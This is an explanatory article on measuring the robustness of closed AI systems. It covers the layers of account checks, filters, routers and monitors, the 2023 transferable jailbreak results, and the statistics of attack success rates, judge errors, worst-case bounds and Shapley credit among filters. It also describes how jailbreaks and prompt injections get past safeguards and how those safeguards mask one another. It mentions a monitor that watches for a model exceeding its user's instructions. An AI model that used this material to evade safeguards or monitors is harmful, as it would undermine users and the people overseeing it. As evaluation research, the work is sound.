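# Measuring the robustness of closed AI systems: which component helps, whether results can be repeated, and how average results relate to the worst case

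## Closed AI systems and how their robustness is tested

A closed AI system is a commercial service that outsiders can use but cannot inspect. Its core is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply to requests. The developer usually adds other software: filters that check for dangerous requests, monitors that track what the model does, a router that can send a request to a different model, and tools such as web search. "System" here means everything between the user's request and the final reply, and a "component" is any part that the developer could replace separately. Robustness is how well the system resists people who try to make it misbehave, for example to get instructions for a weapon or to steal from its user.

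Outsiders mostly measure the robustness of a closed AI system by attacking it and counting how often they succeed. They can send requests and read replies but cannot inspect components or switch them off, so when an attack fails, they often cannot tell what stopped it.

### The path of one request

Suppose a software engineer asks an AI assistant to check her company's web server for weaknesses and write a program that proves one of them is real. The request is legitimate, but a criminal might send the same words, so it will pass through many of the system's safeguards. These are the components and model training meant to prevent harmful use or hijacking. The route described below combines what OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have published about their products. Not every product has every part, and the order varies.

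OpenAI can treat the same request differently depending on the account that sends it. An organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if it carries on, usually after seven days. For two of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may also run extra checks on every request from an account with a risky recent history, including requests that have nothing to do with security or biology. The user sees a message about additional safety checks, then either the answer or the line "This content can't be shown". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a less visible measure, in which the model itself refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk. The model refuses less when the user is a vetted security professional. On a test of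 writing programs that prove a weakness is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under ordinary access and 92% under the vetted programme. Test results for Astra therefore depend on the account used, and a tester who sends hundreds of attacks from a single account may change the system's behaviour partway through the experiment.

The next component is the input filter, a classifier that can block a request before the model answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on its Claude Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, saved memory and web results, so text that the engineer never typed can trigger a block. If she builds her own software on the model through its programming interface (API), she gets more detail than a chat user. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API marks the response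 to a blocked request as a "refusal" and usually gives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the error message also names the category that triggered the filter.

A router may then send the blocked request to another model. On the Fable models, requests about offensive security techniques go to Claude Opus 4.8, which is less capable, and requests about biology go to Opus 5. Chat users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers have to turn rerouting on themselves, and for about an hour after a reroute, the API can send later turns in the conversation directly to the substitute. The replies in those turns contain no handover marker. Only the substitute's name and an entry in the usage record show the switch, so a tester who saved only the text would attribute the substitute's answers to Fable.

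If the engineer's request reaches the model she asked for, the model may refuse in its own words because its developer trained it to, and that refusal looks like any other text. Monitors may also run while the model writes. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has activation classifiers, which detect patterns in the numbers inside the model. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the engineer's screen until a separate check determines whether to continue, and she notices only a delay.

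Another OpenAI monitor checks Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a person using ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may be able to review a paused action, while a task running through the API stops. Business customers can retrieve an alert about such an event, but OpenAI gives the reason only as a "customer-safe description", and gives no reason where it has agreed not to retain the customer's data. One of OpenAI's older APIs does not have this monitor.

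The model has to call tools to examine the server, and the company that built the application can add its own check at this point. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends that the company compare every sensitive action with an approved scope before the action runs. The engineer would see this check as a denied action or a request for her approval. The same document notes that the API and Codex have different safeguards, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

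The output filter comes last and can block a reply before the user sees it. OpenAI scans conversations in two stages. A fast classifier flags anything on a sensitive topic, and a slower model then decides what kind of threat, if any, the reply poses. On Fable, the filter can block a reply when half of it is already on the screen. But if the engineer's software asked for the reply in one piece, with rerouting switched on, Anthropic drops the partial answer, and the result looks as if the filter had stopped the request at the outset. Only the token counts in the usage record (tokens are the word fragments that models process) show that the first model had begun to comply.

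So a refusal may come from the account's history, a filter, a monitor or the model. An early block also hides what the later components would have done, an effect called masking. The labels and notices help, but they depend on developers choosing to provide them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its 319-page system card disclosed a safeguard that acted on some requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...*, describes it as a silent switch to a less capable model, and Willison quotes the card's phrase, "limit effectiveness". Researchers protested, and within days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the switch visible. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on such requests before the change could have unknowingly measured the weakened service.

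### What testers mean by an attack

A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a system to give help its safeguards should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page, and the system follows them against the user's interest. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". OpenAI thinks any model of this type probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

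If some attack probably always exists, calling a system "robust" means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. For example, an attacker may be trying to obtain one working break-in program through an ordinary paid account, with no knowledge of the filters and at most a hundred attempts. The same system may not be judged equally robust if the attacker is allowed ten thousand attempts.

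The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that count as achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts. The person or program that decides whether a reply achieves the goal is called the judge. Early studies searched replies for stock phrases of refusal, but most now use another language model as the judge. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that many judges count any reply short of a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. It also warns that an output filter that resembles the judge can earn a nearly perfect score while missing exactly the harmful replies that the judge misses.

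Testers can have different levels of access to an AI system. With white-box access, a tester has full knowledge of the model and its defences, including the model's internal numbers. With black-box access, the tester can only send requests and read replies. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as permission to repeat a test with the filters off. Most outside researchers who study commercial systems work with black-box access, which is a fairly recent development.

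### What was easier about pictures

The field grew up on image classifiers, programs that look at a picture and return one label from a fixed list. By 2014 researchers had found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. This gave them an unusually clean problem. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case as

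δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

where x is the original picture, f is the classifier, C(x) is the set of altered pictures the rules allow, and d measures how far the two outputs differ. For a classifier, d can simply be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not. The rules might allow each pixel to move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

Researchers cannot compute this maximum exactly for most networks of practical size, but they can bound it. A successful attack gives a lower bound, and a mathematical certificate, where one is available, gives an upper bound. Researchers can also check the test itself by removing the limits on the attack. An unlimited attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so a defence that still survives suggests that the test is faulty.

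Even so, the record was poor. Attackers who adapted to the defence in front of them broke more than 50 defences that had appeared at leading conferences and similar venues, and Rando and colleagues regard the small-change problem as largely unsolved to this day. Language models then removed most of what had made it tractable. Schwinn and colleagues compare the two settings along these lines:

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
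|---|---|---|
| Limits on the attacker | Workable, though incomplete | None |
| Goal | Clear, such as a wrong label | Robustness mixed with the question of how the model ought to behave |
| Automated attacks | Generally reliable | Weak |
| Test data | Standardised | Several notions of harm in one set |
| Access | Generally white-box, open models | Often black-box, commercial models |
| Test frameworks | Standardised | Different from study to study |

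An example of the second row is the copying of copyrighted text, which some tests count as a security failure even though some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A poor score then partly reflects a design choice. The row on automated attacks has probably become the most outdated since 2025, because OpenAI now tests its models with attacker models that revise their approach over several turns.

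Rando and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, reach a similar conclusion. Their table shows which of seven difficulties affect each of six research areas. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are each marked for six, all except the difficulty concerning the boundaries of training data. Reproducibility is one of the six because developers update closed models silently and testers now face "an entire system" with several layers of processing around the model.

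Rando and colleagues raise a fair counterargument that small pixel changes were always a stand-in for real security, and that the field may only look worse because it now studies real security problems. Defenders also have an advantage with language that they lacked with images. Detectors of tiny pixel changes mostly failed, but a filter can recognise the meaning of a harmful request, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that input and output classifiers have performed well in tests. Effective filters benefit the public but make robustness harder to measure, because each one adds another possible explanation for a refusal.

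### The attacks of 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) shows the difficulty best. The team had white-box access to a few small open models and used an automated search to find attacks that worked on them. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zifan Wang then tried the attack on ChatGPT and, to the team's surprise, it worked. The team then tested five commercial models with 388 harmful requests, sending each request first on its own and then with the attacks from the open models added.

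| Model | Success with the plain request | Success with at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The last two rows may not show progress from one Claude model to the next, because even in 2023 it was unclear how much of the resistance came from the model itself. Zou and colleagues noted that the main open model in their search had been trained on ChatGPT's replies. Attacks on it may therefore transfer to OpenAI's models because the models are similar, which would make Claude look more robust by comparison than it was. They suggested building open models that imitate Claude in the same way and seeing whether the success rate rose. Similarity to ChatGPT hardly explains the gap between Claude 1 and Claude 2, though. They also noticed what appeared to be a content filter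 in Claude's chat interface that was absent from its API, and suspected that it made their attacks less successful in the chat interface.

The team had told the companies about the attacks before publishing. Fast Company Middle East reported that this left time to block the exact attacks in the paper, but not the wider class they belonged to. "There is no obvious solution," said Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper, in a report carried by the Deccan Herald. Soon afterwards the developers updated some commercial models, and the updated models resisted the attacks.

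Schwinn and colleagues write that outsiders cannot tell why closed models now resist the attacks of 2023. The developers may have trained the models to resist this kind of attack in general, or they may have put a filter in front of an unchanged model. The resistance may also depend on secrecy, so that the attacks would work again if attackers knew how the defence operated. Security engineers distrust secrecy because they hold that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows its design. Better training should hold against new attacks and through every interface, whereas a filter protects only the products that include it, and secrecy works only until someone figures out the design. Resending the 2023 attacks cannot show which explanation is right, because the researcher gets a refusal in all three cases.

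### Three questions for an evaluator

When a closed system becomes harder to attack, an evaluator needs to find out which component made the difference. Developers can do this by removing one component and rerunning the same test, but outsiders have to infer the answer from delays, labels and error codes, if they can infer it at all.

After an unannounced update, a second team trying to repeat a test cannot know whether it is attacking the same system as the first team. Account histories and rerouted conversations add differences that a version number would not reveal.

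It is also unclear how average results relate to the worst case. The attacks of 2023 failed on roughly 50 of the 388 requests to GPT-3.5. One author then reworked the failed attacks by hand, spending no more than 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work. The average was accurate for the attacks in the experiment but a poor guide to what a person could do with slight changes to them. Rando and colleagues suspect that the same gap exists across the field. They write that newer models may well fail less often on average, but that resistance to the best available attack has barely improved.

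## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is a fraction, so anyone can check its arithmetic. It is harder to justify using two such rates to conclude that one system is safer than another, or that an update made a system harder to attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines when such conclusions are justified. The authors, all at Microsoft, use the theory that social scientists apply to measuring abstract things such as intelligence or democracy.

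### The estimate and the quantity behind it

An attack success rate is an estimate of an unknown quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Suppose that 65% of the patients who take a new drug in a trial are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, and they are estimates of what a doctor wants to know, which is the share of all such patients who would survive on each drug. Nobody can observe that share directly, so it is the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that many studies never specify what their attack success rate estimates.

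Their remedy is to write the threat model as three parts: a criterion s for what really counts as success, a distribution D of the goals an attacker might have, and the conditions C, such as the attacker's access and resources. With one try per goal, the estimand is

α = probability that s(L(P), P) = 1, for a request P drawn from D under the conditions C

where L(P) is the system's reply to the request P. The evaluator has neither s nor D. In their place the evaluator has a judge J and a finite list of requests, and the attack success rate is the share of requests on the list for which J reports a success.

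Two rates can be meaningfully compared only if their estimands are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. Three-year survival on one drug and two-year survival on another, for example, fail the first condition. A larger sample helps with neither condition because it only reduces sampling error. Even a perfect measurement is useless if the criterion makes no sense, such as counting any reply that contains the word "hibiscus" as unsafe.

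An attack success rate can be misleading if answering the test requests wouldn't clearly violate the policy they are meant to test. In one large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, and reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model could do something, and a system that politely answers such a question is scored as less robust.

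Even a good list also stops being a comparable test if a developer includes it in the training data of the next version. Outsiders cannot see a closed system's training data to check whether this has happened.

### How many tries count as one

An attack success rate counts goals, and each goal may get many tries. Let p be the probability that one try succeeds on a given request. One try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent and p stays the same, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

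1 − (1 − p)^K

An attacker's chance of at least one success grows quickly with the number of tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries and a 98% chance in 400.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect behind a well-known result. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, against 0.31 for the automated search that Zou and colleagues had published that summer. But the new attack collected 392 replies to each request, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge. The older attack got a single reply. With 392 tries, a request that has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try succeeds at least once 98% of the time, so the two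 rates don't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which the older attack would use 392 of the 500 candidates that its search produces.

The same problem affects claims that elaborate attacks beat sending the plain request. Chu and colleagues gave 17 attacks about 50 tries per request but sent each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the model's replies set to vary a lot, and got at least one successful reply for 0.83 of the requests. The best attack in Chu and colleagues' study scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. The 160 requests also included the mild political questions, so some of the 0.83 is probably compliance with requests that were never harmful. Still,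 anyone claiming that a new attack works at 50 tries should first show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

Other counting rules are in use too. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if every try works, in order to measure how reliable an attack is. For a request with p = 0.5 and five tries, the choice of rule changes the result from nearly nothing to nearly everything:

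| Rule | The request counts as a success if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One try | the only reply succeeds | 50% |
| At least one of five | any reply succeeds | 97% |
| All of five | every reply succeeds | 3% |

For a defender, a low number in the last row is little comfort, because most attackers need only one success.

A study that uses several attacks must also choose how to turn their results into one rate. If two attacks each work on a different half of the requests, the rate is 100% when a request counts if either attack works, but 50% when the study reports the best single attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found published papers that use the label "Top-1" for both rules, and they often could not find the calculation in a paper's accompanying code.

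The budget can change which attack has the higher success rate. On one open model, Nguyen and colleagues measured 64% for one attack and 32% for another. They then changed the number of tries and the way one of the attacks searched, and the rates became 16% and 66%. The reversal shows that a ranking at one budget can be fragile, but not how much the number of tries mattered by itself, because they ran each version once and changed two things together. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success rate against number of tries, which would be more informative.

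Drawing that curve does not require a new experiment for each budget. If an evaluator has stored M replies to a request, and k of them are successes, then the probability that N replies picked at random include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N things from M. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this is exact arithmetic about the stored replies, but that it describes an attacker only if the tries are genuinely different. When a system returns the same reply to the same request every time, a hundred tries are worth one. On a closed system p may also move during the test. OpenAI's account-level safeguards, for example, can make later tries harder because of what the earlier ones looked like.

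### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system A fails 1% of the time on every harmful request, while system B always fails on 1% of requests and never fails on the rest. A test with one try per request gives both systems a rate of 1%, apart from chance variation. If the attacker tries each request 100 times, the share of requests on which A fails at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For B, the share stays at 1% however many times the attacker tries.

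The formula holds for one request with one value of p, so an evaluator has to apply it to each request before averaging. Putting the average of 1% into the formula and expecting 63% from both systems would be a mistake.

Which system is safer depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs help with one particular request, and can keep asking, will probably get it from A. They will get no help from B unless the request is among the 1% that B answers every time. B's failures are also easier to fix once the developer finds them, because they always occur on the same requests.

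Real systems lie somewhere between A and B, and the mix can change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B Chat the same 100 harmful requests under 49 settings that control how much its replies vary, collecting 49 replies per request each time. The success rate for a single reply stayed around 0.2, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose as the replies became more varied. More variety lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and over 49 tries that small chance adds up to a much larger chance of at least one success.

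Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict the effect of large budgets from small ones. They assume that the values of p across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, the success rate is then approximately

1 − c × N^(−a)

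where a and c come from fitting the curve. The value of a depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. If there are many, a is small and the rate climbs slowly.

The team tested the prediction on 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, using 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses the observed share of successes as the true p for each request, was off by 12.04 points, partly because it sets p to zero for any request with no success in 100 tries. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the simpler method predicted 77% and the fitted curve predicted 89%, while the measured rate was 93%. Against the same model, one attack started with a lower success rate than another but had a higher one by 15 tries.

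These predictions are useful for a developer who expects attackers to automate. But each fitted curve applies only to one attack, one system, one judge and one list of requests. It can forecast the effect of more attempts with that attack, but not how well a different attack would work.

### The worst case is a maximum

Let p(a) now stand for the probability that attack a succeeds against the system, under whatever counting rule the evaluator has chosen. An average-case result estimates

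average = sum over attacks of q(a) × p(a)

where q(a) is the share of attack a in the chosen distribution. Worst-case robustness concerns

worst case = max p(a), over every attack a within the attacker's budget

A lower value for this maximum means a more robust system. The average can fall sharply while the maximum stays the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1% and the maximum is 100%. If the developer blocks nine of the ten, the average falls tenfold to 0.1%, but the maximum is still 100%.

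The nine fixes may still have been worth making. An attacker who tries the pool in random order would need, on average, about 91 tries to find a working attack before the fixes and about 500 after. With a budget of 100 tries, the chance of success falls from about 65% to 10%. But an attacker who has already read about the surviving attack online needs only one try, which is why a threat model covers the attacker's knowledge as well as the budget.

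Anyone reporting an attack success rate also has to state which attacks count. Text has no equivalent of the limits on how much an attack may change an image's pixels, and Rando and colleagues point out that a valid attack is not clearly defined. If any harmful reply counted, a user could paste in harmful text, ask the system to repeat it, and claim a success without learning anything new.

The maximum is at least as large as every p(a) in the set, so one successful attack shows that the maximum is above zero. If the reply really is harmful and the attacker stayed within the threat model, the weakness exists, however many other attacks failed. Repeating the attack gives an estimate of how often it works.

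A failed search is much weaker evidence because it covers only the attacks the tester tried, and the best attack may be one the tester never thought of. A fixed attack set is especially weak evidence because its attacks don't adapt to the system's defences. Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2025 that automated attacks usually had success rates well below 100%, even against models with no defences. If a search often fails on an undefended model, its failure on a defended one is little evidence that the defence works.

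How much a failed search is worth can be put into numbers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from two probabilities: q₁, that a test finds harm if the system is unsafe, and q₀, that it finds harm if the risk is acceptable. When the test finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe change by the factor

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose a skilled team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the factor is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold after a single campaign. If the team would break either kind of system 90% of the time, the factor is 1 and its failure is not evidence. Kaur chose these probabilities as illustrations, and the real ones are hard to find. An evaluator could estimate q₁ by running the same campaign on systems with known weaknesses. Outsiders would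 mostly have to use open models, which may not resemble the closed system they care about.

A formal certificate would supply the upper bound that a failed search cannot. It would prove that p(a) is at most u for every attack in a stated set, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. When u is close to the success rate of the best attack found, the evaluator practically knows the worst case. For image classifiers, researchers developed exact proofs, approximations that need less computation, and proofs that hold with high probability. According to Schwinn and colleagues, most of these methods either did not scale to large datasets or needed much more computation, and a wide gap usually remained between the proven bound and the best known attack. Language models are larger, and natural language is harder to describe mathematically than a range of pixel values. A proof would also need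 a formal definition of a harmful reply, and for a commercial product it would have to cover the filters and routers as well as the model.

### What zero successes show

Without certificates, evaluators often report that none of their attacks worked. Statistics can put a limit on what this means. Suppose that an evaluator makes n independent attempts from some distribution of attacks, each with the same probability p of success, and sees no successes. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

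(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 attempts and no success, the upper limit is about 1%. The exact calculation for a 1% limit gives 299 attempts.

Kaur traces the rule's mathematics to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use the rule when nobody observed a particular side effect in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of such trials, warns that zero events do not prove that a treatment is harmless. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Thoroughness should concern AI evaluators even more, because an attacker, unlike a disease, searches for the weakest point.

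*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection against AI agents that operate a web browser. Handwritten attacks succeeded in 0 of 140 attempts. An automated attacker with black-box access, costing about $10 to run, succeeded in 0 of 50 attempts against Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 0 of 50 against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. By the 3/n rule, the upper limits on the success rate are about 2% for the handwritten attacks and 6% per model for the automated attacker. These limits hold only if the attempts were independent, and 50 variations on one idea may be no more informative than a far smaller number of independent attempts. The paper states that its result sets no bound for a more heavily trained version of the same attacker, or for one with white-box access.

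Even for the attacks that the evaluator sampled, a low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of success over many attempts. If 300 attempts all fail, p could still be 1%, and an attacker would then be almost certain to succeed within 1,000 tries. To be 95% confident that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success over 1,000 tries, an evaluator would have to show that p is below roughly 0.005%. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 60,000 attempts without a success.

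Rare harms make the problem worse. Kaur considers a list of 520 requests, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and asks whether a result with no failures could distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Such a result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, a very small change, while one failure would multiply them by 1.54. A result with no failures is more informative at higher rates, where 138 requests are enough to halve the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. Kaur concludes that existing lists are adequate for common kinds of harm but far too short for rare catastrophic ones. Even 100,000 requests without a failure could not halve the odds of one rate against another half its size if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

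### When the judge is wrong

The calculations so far have assumed that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that it correctly flags a share t of the truly successful attacks (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share f of the failed ones (its false positive rate). If the true success rate is α, the evaluator should expect to measure

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

The first term contains the real successes that the judge noticed, and the second its false alarms. The two errors cancel only by luck.

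Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the expected score is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 0.60. A reader would conclude that the first system is clearly more robust, although the scores differ only because the judge makes different errors on the two systems' replies. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both.

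There is some evidence that such differences occur in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Unusual attacks can also produce confused replies that look like compliance. Different judges can also disagree widely, but the example with 0.46 and 0.60 requires only one judge.

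If the evaluator knows t and f for each system, the formula can be turned around:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

Both systems in the example then get the correct rate of 0.5. To estimate t and f, people have to label a sample of replies from each system, and from each attack if the errors vary by attack. This correction matters most for robust systems. If the true rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the expected score is 5.85%, mostly from false alarms. Halving the true rate would lower the score by less than half a percentage point.

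False positives accumulate over repeated tries. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, independently each time, then after 50 tries it will have counted at least one success for 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, of requests, even if no attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues give this example, and their experiment suggests the same problem. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success for all 50 requests, while a language model judge with a stricter definition of success did so for 50% of them. One author read the replies and informally estimated the figure at about 42%.

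*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges against 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models, some of them from an attack that made up to 10,000 tries per request. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The result therefore describes accuracy on suspicious replies and probably understates accuracy on all replies. It is still worrying for repeated attacks, because the judge has many chances to count a suspicious reply as a success. The paper proposes multiplying the measured rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for successes the judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it didn't flag.

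Missed successes also explain why Rando and colleagues warn about output filters that resemble the judge. If 1,000 attacks draw 100 harmful replies from an unfiltered model, and the judge flags 80 of them with no false alarms, the measured rate is 8% and the true rate is 10%. If the developer then adds a filter that works exactly like the judge, it blocks those 80 replies and lets the other 20 through. The judge does not flag those 20 either, so the measured rate falls to zero while the true rate is 2%.

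A better filter blocks 90 of the 100 harmful replies, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Ten get through, and the judge recognises about eight of them. This system's true rate is 1%, half that of the other. But its measured rate is 0.8% and the other's is zero, so an evaluator who trusted the measured rates would pick the worse filter.

In the formula, the copycat filter has reduced t to zero for the remaining replies, so correcting the score with a value of t from the unfiltered model would not help. Even partial overlap can distort the result, and it could easily arise by accident if the developer and the evaluator build on the same language model or training data. Outsiders usually cannot check for overlap because they do not know what the filter is, but they can have people read a random sample of the replies that got through, including those the judge called harmless.

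## How a gain in robustness can be divided among components

Suppose a company offers an AI model without filters, and 40 of the 100 attacks on a fixed list succeed against it. The company then adds an input filter and an output filter, and the attack success rate (ASR) on the same list falls to 8%. Its engineers also test each filter alone:

| Filters switched on | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
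| Input filter only | 12% |
| Output filter only | 10% |
| Both | 8% |

These figures are invented, with a judge that makes no mistakes and attacks that give the same result every time. Even with these simplifications, the 32-point gain can be divided among the filters in several defensible ways, and an outsider who sees only the 40% and the 8% cannot calculate any of them.

### The system as a function

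McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built systems of this kind from open models in order to attack them. In slightly simplified notation, they describe such a system as

reply(q) = m(q) if f(q) < t and g(m(q)) < u; otherwise nothing

where q is the request and m(q) is the model's answer. The input filter f gives the request a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful it looks, and the system blocks the request if the score reaches the threshold t. The output filter g and its threshold u do the same for the answer.

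The model can also refuse, and then the attack fails without help from either filter. So an attack needs to get past three components:

success(q) = I(q) × M(q) × O(q)

For each attack, I is 1 if the input filter lets the request through, M is 1 if the model gives a harmful answer, and O is 1 if the output filter lets that answer through. Otherwise they are 0. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of I × M × O over all the attacks. A single zero makes the product zero, so someone who sees only the product can't tell which component stopped the attack, or whether another would have stopped it anyway.

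Masking makes this worse. The components run in order, so if the input filter blocks a request, the model never answers it and the output filter has nothing to check. M and O then have no recorded value, even in the company's own logs.

The company's engineers can avoid this problem because they tested each filter separately. Of the 40 attacks that beat the bare model, 8 get past both filters. The input filter alone lets 12 through, so the output filter must catch 4 that the input filter misses. The output filter alone lets 10 through, so the input filter must catch 2 that the output filter misses. Either filter alone would stop the remaining 26.

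| | Output filter lets through | Output filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Input filter lets through** | 8 | 4 |
| **Input filter blocks** | 2 | 26 |

Now suppose the engineers had only counted blocks in the logs of the finished system. For these 40 attacks, the logs would show 28 blocks by the input filter and 4 by the output filter. The output filter has so few because it comes last. It would stop 30 of the 40 if it saw them all, which makes it slightly better than the input filter.

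### Three ways to share 32 points

Ablation is the usual way to measure a component's contribution. It means removing or replacing the component and rerunning the same test. Removing the input filter raises the full system's ASR from 8% to 10%, a contribution of 2 points. Removing the output filter instead raises it to 12%, a contribution of 4 points. These contributions add up to only 6 of the 32 points gained. The other 26 points come from attacks that both filters catch, and ablation attributes them to neither filter because removing one leaves the other to block those attacks.

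Starting from the bare model gives the opposite result. Adding the input filter first takes the ASR from 40% to 12%, a gain of 28 points, and adding the output filter first gains 30. The sum of 58 points counts the 26 shared attacks twice.

Both calculations are useful, but neither divides the actual gain among the components. If the company wants to save money by dropping the input filter, it should look at the 2 points it would lose. If it can afford only one filter, it should compare 28 with 30.

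Adding the filters one after the other produces shares that sum to 32, but the shares depend on the order. The input filter gets 28 points if it is added first and 2 if it is added second. Banks have the same problem when a forecast made by several models turns out wrong. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a company that expected to sell 16 units at $2 but sold 10 at $1, which makes the forecast $22 too high. The price accounts for $16 of the error if it is corrected first, but only $10 if the volume is corrected first. Part of the error exists only because both numbers were wrong, and all of that part is assigned to whichever number is corrected first. Likewise, whichever filter is added first gets credit for all 26 shared attacks.

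Mei and Lin recommend averaging over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, which, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, recounts, Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a component i of a system,

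credit(i) = average, over all orders of adding the components, of (ASR just before adding i − ASR just after)

Two filters have only two orders, so the calculation is short:

input filter = (28 + 2) / 2 = 15

output filter = (30 + 4) / 2 = 17

The shares sum to 32. In effect, the method credits each filter with the attacks that only it catches and half of the 26 that both catch. It also gives equal credit to interchangeable components and none to a component that never changes the result.

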